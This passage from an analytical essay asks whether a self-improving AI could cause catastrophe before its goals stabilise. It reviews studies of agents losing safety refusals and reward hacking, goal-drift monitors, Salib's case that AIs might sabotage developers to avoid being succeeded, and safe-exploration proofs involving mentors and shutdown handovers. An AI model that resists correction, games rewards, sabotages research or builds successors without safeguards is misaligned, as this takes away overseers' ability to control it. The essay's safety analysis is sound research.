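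Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this problem. If the designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. The same can happen if they want its utility function to change gradually as it learns what people value. Any later function would be worse by the agent's present standards, so it would prefer to become an agent that no longer learns, and it might stop halfway through learning human values.

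The argument from drift therefore has the same problem as the argument from possible goals, since a catastrophe caused by goals the AI protects is a catastrophic end rather than a stage on the way to stability. Dangerous goals might be temporary before an AI can protect them, but an AI that can't foresee the effects of rewriting itself might also be too weak to do much harm. Drift can cause a catastrophe on the path only if the AI becomes able to cause one before it can keep its goals fixed.

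An AI might be able to design a deadly microbe before it can preserve its goals through a rewrite, because the first requires knowledge of biology and the second requires an understanding of its own workings. Its makers might also continue to retrain and replace it after it became dangerous. But the better an AI is at redesigning itself, the more likely it is to understand how a redesign would affect its goals, so the period in which it is dangerous but can't preserve them might be short.

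### Experiments on systems that change themselves

Some AI systems already change themselves in limited ways, and researchers have begun to measure how this affects their behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents built on language models, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running programs. These agents can retrain the underlying model, store memories of past tasks, create or download tools, or reorganise how they work. Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when such changes have unintended and undesirable results.

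In one experiment, a coding agent worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, was not retrained. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. Afterwards, when it could read its notes, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

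Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained themselves, some by making up coding problems and solving them. All the models that had learned from data they generated became less safe by the researchers' measures. When the researchers repeated the coding exercise with two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety tended to fall as training went on. Several of the self-trained models were base models, which haven't had the usual further training in how to respond to people, so they are a poor guide to finished products. But an agent that had learned to use a computer through tasks suited to its weaknesses also became less safe. Before training itself, it had refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on fraudulent websites, and afterward it did neither.

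The decline in so many models suggests that the errors tend to go in one direction. This is partly because a system that refuses 99.4 per cent of harmful requests can hardly become safer. But the methods these agents use to change themselves are also designed to improve their performance on tasks, so nothing in the process protects a cautious habit that doesn't help with the tasks. The process also has no step that corresponds to Gandhi considering the pill, so these agents are closer to Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent than to their realistic one.

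Shao and colleagues found a different problem when they gave models a record of earlier work. They wrote 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with past actions and the feedback they had received, and tried them on seven leading models of the time. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had scored well in the past but was bad for the user or for others with a stake in the result. For example, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths. Shao and colleagues described this as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Because the researchers wrote these records themselves, the tests might have exaggerated the problem, but they reported similar results when agents built up their own memories in simulated conversations.

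*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes two ways in which this kind of change can reinforce itself. An agent rewarded for breaking a rule becomes more likely to break it again, and other agents in a group may then imitate it. In experiments with open and commercial models, initially aligned agents quickly moved towards unaligned behaviour, and current reward-based alignment methods gave only limited protection. This is some evidence that errors can accumulate. But if agents settle into bad behaviour and stay there, the result fits the end claim better than the path claim.

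Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, reported much less drift. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, up to 20 rounds to improve its work on each of 189 tasks, split equally between programming, mathematics and answering questions truthfully. After each round, a monitoring system measured how far the output had changed in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern, and combined these measurements into a "Goal Drift Index". The index averaged 0.320 for programming, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness, below the danger threshold of 0.44 that the researchers had derived from a small trial. It rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds. Quality improved by about 18 per cent in programming and 17 per cent in mathematics, but by only 4 per cent in truthfulness.

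This looks like the case in which something keeps drift within limits, but the evidence is weak. The monitoring system stopped work on a task whenever the index passed 0.44, so we would expect the averages to stay below that, as they did. Sahoo and colleagues also gave two very different figures, 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent, for the share of tasks that settled within 20 rounds, and whether the process settles is one of the things we most need to know.

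Despite its name, the index doesn't measure goals. Switching from British to American spelling could raise a model's score, while starting to deceive people might not if the model kept the same style. The monitoring system recorded 170 violations of its rules in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications. It recorded none in programming or mathematics, where it is easier to check whether a rule has been followed.

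### From drift to dangerous drift

The first premise of the drift argument has the best support. These experiments used only a few kinds of system, but they showed that a system can lose behaviour its makers wanted while it gets better at its tasks, even when no one attacks it or intends the change.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Safety kept falling during 200 steps of self-training, but the drift index levelled off within five rounds. The different methods and measures could easily explain this. None of these experiments followed an AI through a long series of successors that each designed the next, so the fourth premise, about how many generations an AI takes to settle, remains a guess.

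The third premise is missing, because nobody in these studies observed an AI drifting from goals that left room for people to goals that didn't. The coding agent became more willing to help people who asked for harmful code. That is a real danger, but a smaller one than an AI that wants to cause harm, and it is closer to Goertzel's worry about "nasty humans." The medical agent's advice could kill a patient, and an agent that invents facts could mislead many people, but neither is close to mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

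The argument is more convincing if it claims that the system loses caution, rather than that it acquires dangerous goals. The twelfth version of the river AI had no goal of killing anyone. Suppose the first version always consulted biologists before it released an organism, and this slowed its work. If each generation keeps whatever made the last one faster, the habit of consulting biologists could disappear within a few generations, even though the goal of cleaning rivers never changed. The experiments give some support to this form of the argument, because their agents lost cautious habits while learning to do their tasks better.

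But the loss of a habit is easier to reverse than a new goal that the system defends. The coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests without its notes, so its developers could have restored much of its caution by taking the notes away. To do that, they would have had to notice the change before the agent controlled anything that could kill people.

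## Whether the power to do harm arrives before good judgement

An AI could also do great harm without becoming less cautious, if it was never cautious enough. The twelfth version of the river AI could already design and release a microbe, but only later versions understood living things well enough to see why they shouldn't. This argument comes closest to the path claim. Even if a self-improving AI will end up with good goals and sound judgement, it may gain the power to do irreversible harm first. The danger then depends largely on how long that gap lasts and what the AI does during it.

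### Goals that improve through criticism

Some of the people most confident that an AGI would reach good goals are critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise their guesses. The physicist David Deutsch applied this view to AGI. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) contrasts an AGI with a chess program, which engineers improve by confining its search ever more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could play for the most interesting position, invent a new game or decide not to win. Its objectives would be ideas like any others, and it would keep criticising and improving them. Deutsch counts anything that thinks in this way as a person.

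Deutsch thinks some AGIs will be criminals, and that AGIs could be very dangerous in exactly the way humans are. But he holds that members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence, so the way to prevent a catastrophe is to give AGIs full human rights and bring them up within our culture. He thinks an AGI forced to obey its makers would be a slave, with a moral right to rebel. The host of the interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026) says Deutsch still believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

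Deutsch also gives two reasons to doubt that an AGI with terrible goals would be unusually powerful. He thinks that forcing a mind's creativity into one obsession makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He also argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough speed and memory, which technology can supply. The first reason is only partly reassuring, since fanatics have often been inventive enough to kill many people. The second is reassuring only if the technology reaches people before the AGI becomes dangerous.

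Eli Tyre, who believes that AGI would lead to human extinction by default, summarized the critical rationalists' position in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*. Those who responded to the summary seemed to agree that it was accurate. On their view, an AGI might get "hung up" on bad ideas for a while, as neurotic people do, and a powerful one might do a lot of damage before it recovered. They thought this fell far short of doom by default.

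They may be right about that, but they have conceded that the path claim could be true. To estimate how likely it is, we would need to know how long a mind can stay stuck. Deutsch's own example is discouraging. He says early humans could already think creatively, but their cultures suppressed new ideas so effectively that almost nothing improved for hundreds of thousands of years. An AGI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would still take 200 years to get through 200,000 years of such stagnation.

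Deutsch concludes instead that stuck minds are too uncreative to transform the planet. But he also says that early humans' knowledge, though crude and full of dangerous errors, was good enough to make them the top predator. Humans could therefore harm other large animals long before they had good judgement. An AGI might recover much faster than our ancestors did, because it could start with everything people have learned since about correcting mistakes. Deutsch doesn't estimate how long that would take.

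### Why criticism might not lead to good goals

Tyre agreed that an AGI's goals would be ideas and would change. He expected them to change more easily than a person's, since an AGI could edit its own code. He also thought it would be abhorrent to lock his own present values into an AGI. But he didn't think criticism would necessarily bring an AGI's goals closer to ours.

He argued that an agent can judge a goal only by other goals it already has. A student deciding whether to become a doctor might consider how happy he would be, how many lives he would save and how much he would earn. If somebody urged him to spend his life painting things orange instead, because that would put more orange things in the world, he would ignore the advice. The reasoning is valid, but he doesn't care how many things are orange. He can question whether to want money, but only by appealing to something else he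 wants, such as security. Eventually he must reach goals that he holds for no further reason, or a circle of goals that support one another.

As criticism removes the contradictions among an agent's goals, they should settle into a set the agent has no reason to change. Tyre thought there were many such sets. He imagined a pill that changes a person's sex drive, and said that asexual people wouldn't want a stronger drive, while people with a strong one would hate to lose it. He based this on worksheets from his workshops, but they are weak evidence because the question on them was a different one, whether people would rather make everyone in the world asexual or bisexual. He also speculated that many high-functioning sociopaths would refuse a pill that gave them empathy.

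If there are many stable sets of goals, the one an agent reaches depends on where it starts. Most people are born with a dislike of pain, a sense of fairness and some empathy, and moral arguments persuade them by appealing to these feelings. Tyre pointed out that these feelings come from our evolutionary history. An AGI would begin with different urges, which he said he couldn't predict, and could criticise its goals as honestly as we do and still end up with no concern for people. He thought we couldn't argue a paperclip maximizer out of its goal because it has almost nothing in common with ours.

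One critical rationalist suggested that AGIs that wanted only to understand the universe would keep human civilisation going, because they could learn from it how to cooperate. Tyre replied that our usefulness would save us only if leaving our civilisation alone were the best of all the AGIs' options, and that they might learn more by reading our books and then experimenting on us.

Tyre's argument gives good reason to doubt that an AGI would always recover from bad goals, but it doesn't establish that extinction is the default. He assumed from the start that AGIs could destroy humanity if they were motivated to. Near the end, he acknowledged that alien goals alone are not a strong argument for doom, and he relied on a brief appeal to instrumental convergence to complete the case. His argument is also weaker for an AI that learns from human writing, because such an AI may start with concerns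 closer to human ones and so be easier to persuade with moral arguments.

If Tyre is right and an AGI settles permanently on bad goals, any catastrophe that follows is a catastrophic end. But his account also allows for a catastrophe on the path. An AGI might start with some concern for people and several goals that conflict with it, and take many generations to resolve the conflict in people's favour, during which it could cause a catastrophe.

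### Whether intelligence brings empathy

Goertzel suggests that great intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness. He could be right if a mind broad enough to understand others in detail also came to care about them.

But understanding what someone feels is different from minding when they suffer. A con artist may be very good at reading his victims' feelings and not mind hurting them. Tyre listed empathy among the emotional reactions that evolved in humans to solve particular problems of survival and cooperation, and he thought an AGI wouldn't gain it just by becoming intelligent.

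In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers connected this disagreement with an older one between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought a perfectly rational being could have any values, whereas Kant thought a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion" too. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He noted that a system might be intelligent without being rational, and that Kant may have been describing a special kind of rationality that already includes morality.

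Even if Kant was right, an AI's power might grow faster than its morality. Chalmers also noted that if intelligence shapes values, people will find it harder to control the values of later systems, because a more intelligent system might reject its predecessor's values as irrational. This could be dangerous partway through self-improvement. If the fifth version had a rule against releasing organisms, the tenth might see that nobody had given a good argument for the rule without yet being clever enough to find one.

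Chalmers wrote that we can expect disaster if a powerful AI has the wrong values "at any point". If he is right, the path claim is very plausible, but his reasons don't fully support his statement. He argued that if an AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect humans to survive "in the long run". An AI that was neutral for only a month before it came to value people might not have time to do them much harm.

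### Taking power and passing on values

KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, argued briefly on LessWrong that the power to do harm would come before good judgement. To become more capable while keeping its values, an AI would need to understand itself extremely well and solve difficult philosophical problems. KvmanThinking thought an AI intelligent enough to do this would already be intelligent enough to take over the world. One commenter agreed and cited a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI becomes dangerously capable before it solves its own alignment problem.

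The conclusion is plausible, but no AI has taken over the world or built a faithful successor, so nobody knows which is harder. An AI trained mainly to do AI research might find building the successor easier, because only a takeover would require it to defeat people who were trying to stop it.

An AI may also have no reason to take power as soon as it can. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that taking over the world is useful to an AI only if its goals extend far enough into the future. But a catastrophe doesn't require a takeover, or even a wish for power. The river microbe could spread around the world without the AI controlling any government, so an AI may be able to cause a catastrophe before it is able to rule.

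If an AI takes power before it can pass on its values, its next decision determines whether the catastrophe comes from temporary goals or final ones. It might refuse to change itself until it has learned to do so safely, and then the goals it had at the takeover would be its final goals. Or it might keep improving without knowing how to preserve its goals, and a later version might regret what the earlier one did.

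### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that many AIs would refuse to take that risk. He observes that people's usual reasons to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI considering building one. The successor might have different goals, want the same resources and be strong enough to take them.

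Salib argued that an AI may not avoid this by giving its successor the same objective, because AIs often don't learn the objective that their makers use to train them. For example, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. The AI learned to value the keys themselves, and kept collecting all of them in a setting with twice as many keys as chests.

An AI that makes paperclips might similarly learn to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward for paperclips, the successor might discover that casting them is faster and use all the metal for that, which would be a disaster by the first AI's values. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its real goals among billions of parameters and copy them into the successor, which nobody knows how to do.

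Salib then considered three abilities an AI might acquire: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its present goals. The AI's behaviour would depend on the order in which it acquired them. He first rated how dangerous each order looks for humanity, then asked how dangerous the world would be if that order were likely.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order is likely |
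|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High | Low |
| Recognise, improve, align | Pauses from the start | Low | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Pauses from the start | Low | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves without pausing | High | Low |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves without pausing | High | Low |

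Some of the orders are rated lower because of what they would imply about alignment. If an AI was likely to master alignment before it could improve itself, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. In that case people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve alignment soon. If alignment was likely to come before an AI recognised the risk, it would have to happen without deliberate effort, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent mind discovers the same moral truths.

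Salib thought the order "recognise, improve, align" was by far the most likely, because most people can understand the danger of a misaligned AI, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way." On Lawfare's podcast he made the more modest claim that if awareness of the risk comes first, the danger is somewhat lower than in the standard story.

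Critics replied that an AI could improve itself a lot without changing its goals. It could run on faster chips, make temporary copies of itself that it deletes after each task, or train narrow programs to do particular jobs. Salib had anticipated some of this, noting that copies may compete. If an AI's goal is to personally bend as much metal as possible, it gains nothing when a copy bends some. Large groups of agents, such as companies, also often act against the goals of their members. He also thought that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities. These risks are real, but an AI might well accept them, especially if it expected its makers to replace it soon.

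Another reply, from a commenter on KvmanThinking's post, was that reluctance has to be almost universal to make a difference. If 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a more capable successor, the one that doesn't care will build it. Chalmers had suggested in 2010 that a single AI that greatly valued building better AIs might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion if it came first, but that any AIs that already existed might be able to stop it.

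The most serious difficulty for Salib's argument is that developers want better AI whether or not their AIs do. A commenter pointed out that the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT had used earlier versions to help make the current ones. Another thought that one of today's AI agents, if asked to speed up a piece of code, would be very unlikely to check whether the code might help train a rival. An AI may be able to explain a risk it faces without acting on it. Salib's argument works best for an AI that has stable goals and acts to protect them, and current systems may not be like that.

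He suggested that AIs might resist their developers by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware, and that this could prevent humanity from building a superintelligence. But an AI that secretly sabotaged research to protect itself would already be out of its makers' control, and people would have to hope that it did nothing worse.

Chalmers proposed a safer version of the same reluctance. Developers could design each early system to strongly dislike creating successors, then study it carefully before deciding whether to build the next one.

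### An example with three thresholds

Salib's three abilities don't include the power to cause a catastrophe, which the path claim depends on. To see how that power fits in, imagine an AI that crosses three thresholds:

- At the harm threshold, it becomes able to cause a catastrophe.
- At the self-alignment threshold, it becomes able to build successors that keep its goals.
- At the threshold of moral competence, its goals and judgement become good enough that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe on purpose or by accident.

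The AI gains the power to do harm, moral competence and the ability to align its successors at generations 10, 20 and 30, in some order. While it has the power to do harm but lacks moral competence, each generation carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. Once it is morally competent, each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of permanently destroying that competence, until the AI can align its successors. It locks in its goals as soon as it can, so an AI that reaches self-alignment before moral competence never becomes morally competent. All these numbers are invented.

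| Order of thresholds | Risk of catastrophe on the path | Final goals, if there is no catastrophe first |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence, self-alignment, harm | 0% | Usually good |
| Moral competence, harm, self-alignment | 3% | Usually good |
| Harm, moral competence, self-alignment | 19% | Usually good |
| Harm, self-alignment, moral competence | 18% | Bad |
| Self-alignment, harm, moral competence | 0% | Bad |
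| Self-alignment, moral competence, harm | 0% | Bad |

The risk on the path is large only when the AI reaches the harm threshold first. The order "harm, moral competence, self-alignment" fits the path claim best, because the AI usually ends up with good goals but still has about a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe before it gets them. In the last two rows, the path is safe only because the AI has already locked in bad goals by the time it becomes dangerous, so any catastrophe it causes counts as a catastrophic end.

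An AI might choose not to fix its goals as soon as it could. Tyre hoped that AGIs would help people work out what is right, and an AI that wanted to do this would leave its goals open to revision. In the fifth row, such an AI would become morally competent at generation 30 instead of never, which would give it a much better chance of a good end. But it would spend ten generations able to cause a catastrophe but not yet competent to avoid one, so the risk on the path would rise from zero to 18 per cent.

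The river AI differs because its goals were good all along and it lacked only knowledge. Making those goals permanent wouldn't have stopped it from learning more biology. For an AI like this, the dangerous period runs from the harm threshold to moral competence, regardless of when it achieves self-alignment.

The length of the gap matters as much as the order. If moral competence came only three generations after the power to do harm, the risk would be about 6 per cent. If the AI reached the harm threshold five generations sooner because it had learned to copy itself and run faster, the gap would last 15 generations and the risk would be about 26 per cent. The kinds of self-improvement that seemed safest to Salib's critics could therefore increase the risk, because they add power without improving judgement.

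A pause like the one Salib predicted would help if it began before the AI reached the harm threshold, but a later pause would keep the AI in the dangerous period for as long as it lasted. Salib expected the pause at about human ability, but he also wrote that AIs well short of superintelligence could pose dangers on the scale of nuclear war or pandemics. If so, the AI might pause after crossing the threshold.

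### Evidence about the order

Humans are the only species we know of that can both cause a catastrophe and try to build minds more capable than their own. People could kill millions long before anyone thought about how to align an AI, and they still can't align one. This suggests that the harm threshold comes before self-alignment. But humans are only one example, and an AI may have advantages that people lack, such as the ability to inspect and edit its own program.

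The evidence about moral competence is more mixed. Salib described AIs that lost points whenever they died in a video game. They learned to crash the game just before they lost, using complicated attacks that human players would have had trouble finding. They could break the game but had no idea that their designers wanted them to play it well. But language models could give sensible moral reasons before most people thought them capable of causing a catastrophe. If their behaviour matched those reasons, at least part of moral competence would have arrived before the power to do harm.

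But moral competence also requires knowing what one's actions will do, and the power to act often comes before that knowledge, as it did when people took rabbits to Australia. Similarly, an AI might design a microbe from laboratory data but be unable to predict how it would spread through rivers without years of observations that nobody had made. This is probably the best reason to expect a dangerous gap between power and judgement, and it applies even to an AI with excellent goals. We can't infer from it how long the gap would last or how often an AI would act before it knew enough.

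The order also depends partly on people. The twelfth version of the river AI could release a microbe because somebody had let it run laboratories. Until an AI can get such equipment for itself, its makers can delay it from reaching the harm threshold by withholding that equipment.

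## Learning by trial when some errors cannot be undone

An AI that lacks years of observations about rivers has a quick way to get some, which is to release the microbe and watch what happens. This suggests an argument for the path claim that doesn't depend on bad goals, drift or a wish for power:

1. No AI can work out everything about the world in advance, so it has to learn some things by trying them.
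2. Some trials have catastrophic results that nobody can undo.
3. The AI can't always tell beforehand which trials those are.
4. It keeps trying new things for as long as it is improving.

If all four premises are true, a long enough period of learning will probably include a fatal trial. Researchers have proved something close to this for one idealised kind of learner.

### Two levers

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number called a reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. It starts without information about which actions lead to high rewards, so it has to divide its time between exploitation (repeating the actions that have produced the most reward so far) and exploration (trying other actions that might produce more).

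Suppose an agent faces two levers. It has pulled the left lever many times and received half a point each time, but it has never pulled the right one. It could be in either of two worlds. In the generous world, the right lever gives a full point every time. In the deadly world, once the agent pulls the right lever, neither lever ever gives points again.

As long as the agent pulls only the left lever, it sees the same thing in both worlds, so it has no basis for behaving differently in them. If it never pulls the right lever, it loses half a point per turn forever in the generous world. An agent guaranteed to find the best policy in either world must therefore eventually pull the right lever, and it will do so in the deadly world too. If it had started with the right lever, the same reasoning would have required it to try the left.

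A common way to explore is to act at random now and then. If the agent pulls a random lever 1 time in 100, it has a 1 in 200 chance of pulling the right-hand lever each turn. In the deadly world, it will more likely than not have ended everything by turn 139.

Much reinforcement learning research avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always return to where it was. This assumption is reasonable for a video game, which restarts when the player dies.

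### What the theorem proves

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They studied agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. Let h be everything that has happened so far, V*(h) the expected future reward of the best policy from that point, and V(h) the expected future reward of the agent's own policy, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is that, as time passes,

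V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1,

in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The best policy is the best one available from the agent's present position. An agent that has pulled the deadly lever therefore counts as optimal, because nothing it could do from there would earn any more.

The theorem also needs an assumption about the real world, called No Heaven, that no course of action brings almost perfect reward forever. The assumption is needed because an agent that found such a course could safely stop exploring.

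Cohen and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with some fixed minimum chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it became unable to destroy itself.

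The proof resembles the argument about the levers:

1. Choose any plan that the agent keeps getting the opportunity to carry out, and suppose it does so only 1,000 times.
2. Imagine another world exactly like the real one, except that the 1,001st attempt brings perfect reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way.
4. In the imaginary world, perfect reward is repeatedly one attempt away and the agent never takes it. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
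5. The same reasoning applies to any other finite number of attempts, so the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the chance that the event hasn't happened after N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which approaches zero.

For example, an asymptotically optimal AI that kept getting opportunities to cause the deaths of a third of humanity would eventually do so, even if it had no interest in killing anyone.

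But the theorem doesn't specify when the catastrophe would happen. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of causing it, the total risk would take about 693,000 attempts to reach 50 per cent, and the AI could leave longer and longer gaps between attempts. The catastrophe might also become inaccessible for a good reason, such as people permanently taking away the AI's laboratories. The theorem applies to good events too, so the same AI would also try every plan for curing a disease.

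### Systems that don't have to try everything

Few people who understood this guarantee would want an AI to have it. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. He was better off not jumping, even though a person who never tries it isn't asymptotically optimal.

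An agent that weighs probabilities can also decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, which I have restated with levers, one lever always pays half a point. The other pays nothing until some unknown time and one point forever after, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it never starts paying. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn. At the start, there is a 25 per cent chance that the uncertain lever already pays. Trying it once is worth 0.5875 and ignoring it is worth 0.5, so the agent should try. If it tries at turn 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the lever will ever pay falls to one in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should leave the lever alone, even though that might be a mistake.

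An AI trained on human records has even less need to try everything. It can learn from books that jumping off buildings kills people and that rabbits brought to Australia spread across the continent. Its makers want it to do well in this world, not to be optimal in every world a computer could describe. The theorem doesn't apply to such a system, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that the system would cause a catastrophe.

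A weaker argument still holds. Human records describe what people have already tried, so they don't cover something like a newly designed microbe. An AI that does original science will keep meeting situations outside those records, where it has to act, ask somebody or leave things alone. No general theorem can settle how often it will act or how often that will be fatal, because both depend on the particular system.

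An AI could also release the microbe without meaning to experiment. If it had wrongly concluded from its records that the microbe was safe, the release would be exploitation, since the AI would be doing what it expected to work best. Making an AI less eager to experiment wouldn't prevent this. The AI would also have to recognise when it didn't know enough.

### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduces an agent that treats anything new as a possible disaster. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world might work. Starting with the most probable, it collects models until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result across those models.

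Suppose the river AI gives a 60 per cent probability to a model in which the microbe cleans the river, 30 per cent to one in which the microbe dies out, and 10 per cent to one in which it kills people. The first two models cover only 90 per cent, so the AI includes the third and doesn't release the microbe. If the probabilities were 70, 26 and 4 per cent, the first two would cover 96 per cent, so the AI would ignore the deadly model and might release the microbe.

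Cohen and Hutter proved that a pessimistic enough agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless a mentor (a person or a trusted program) chooses the action. Their proof almost reverses the one about curiosity. For any such event, they imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, the agent can have no evidence for the real world over the imaginary one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the imaginary world in its collection, it will avoid causing the event or ask the mentor what to do. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but the event must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent.

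If β is the share of belief that the agent covers and w is the probability it gave the imaginary world at the start, the chance that it breaks this rule is at most

(1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million, β has to be 99.999999 per cent to bring this limit down to 1 per cent. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise w and so lower the β required.

For the same reason, the agent avoids unprecedented good events, such as the first cure for a disease. In the long run it does at least as well as its mentor and can do better, but a company that wanted discoveries would be tempted to make it less pessimistic. Nobody can run the agent exactly as defined, except with very simple models of the world.

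### Asking someone who knows

The pessimistic agent needs a mentor because it would otherwise learn very little. In the paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues also proposed an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do all its exploring. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one in five chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better than all three and its mentor, and handed over control on about 7 per cent of turns.

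In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examined how much help such an agent needs. As in the hazard formula, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. They proved that in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a high rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent can also learn it safely when mistakes are fatal. Over a long enough run, its total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

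This result assumes local generalization, which means that if the mentor considers an action safe in one situation, it is probably safe in a similar one. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world they can permanently damage, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They think theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn reward in such a world while gradually learning to manage without help.

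The agent may learn to manage without help very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on requests for help over T steps grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Leaving out constant factors, which could be large, a million steps would involve about 32,000 requests if n is 1, about 530,000 if n is 10 and about 930,000 if n is 100. Describing a river probably takes more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggested that starting with existing data could reduce the requests considerably, but said the method wasn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

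Even a perfect version would be only about as safe as its mentor, and mentors can misjudge danger, as the people who took rabbits to Australia did. Safety also depends on what the agent asks. Cohen and Hutter pointed out that a mentor who might never stumble into a complicated disaster alone could still fail to recognise one when somebody else proposes it. For example, a biologist asked how to clean the river would probably suggest filters, but if shown the AI's design for a microbe, might see nothing wrong and approve its release.

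### Newer safeguards and simulation

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor as soon as a specified catastrophic event occurs, and the mentor can then shut it down. If the specified event is a plague that has already spread, the handover comes too late, so the designers would have to specify an early sign of the plague instead. The paper also acknowledges that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, and that the mentor might then be unable to stop the successor. This problem is especially serious for a self-improving AI.

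Another approach is to allow only actions that the agent can probably undo. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) presents a "Reversibility Shield", which estimates the chance that an agent could return to its starting conditions after an action, and allows the action only if that chance is high enough. The estimate relies on labels for the states from which there is no return, so someone must already know which states those are. The paper contrasts the shield with a method that plans ahead to avoid traps but often gets stuck in them early on, while it is still learning. The path claim places the danger before the point at which such an agent would be safest.

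An AI can also make its mistakes in a simulation. The river AI could release a million simulated microbes without hurting anyone, but a simulated river contains only what its programmers know about rivers. If the real microbe spreads by an undiscovered route, the simulation won't include that route. A trial in a sealed tank could reveal more, though it would take longer and might still leave out whatever made the real river dangerous.

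Cohen and colleagues compared the problem to raising a child. Parents set limits so that a child can break an arm but not a neck, and they hope that by adulthood the child will know which risks never to take. This works for humans partly because the parents have already been adults.

### Developers pull levers too

Developers also learn by trial. They build a version, see what it does and change the next one. If they can find out whether a powerful AI is safe only by building it and letting it act, they are in the same position as the agent that has never pulled the right lever.

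AI developers don't have to try every risky action, since nobody requires them to find the best policy in every possible world. But several companies are making these decisions separately. If ten companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to launch, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches it is about 65 per cent. An industry can therefore explore recklessly even if each company is fairly careful. Developers also have no mentor to ask, because nobody has built such a system before.

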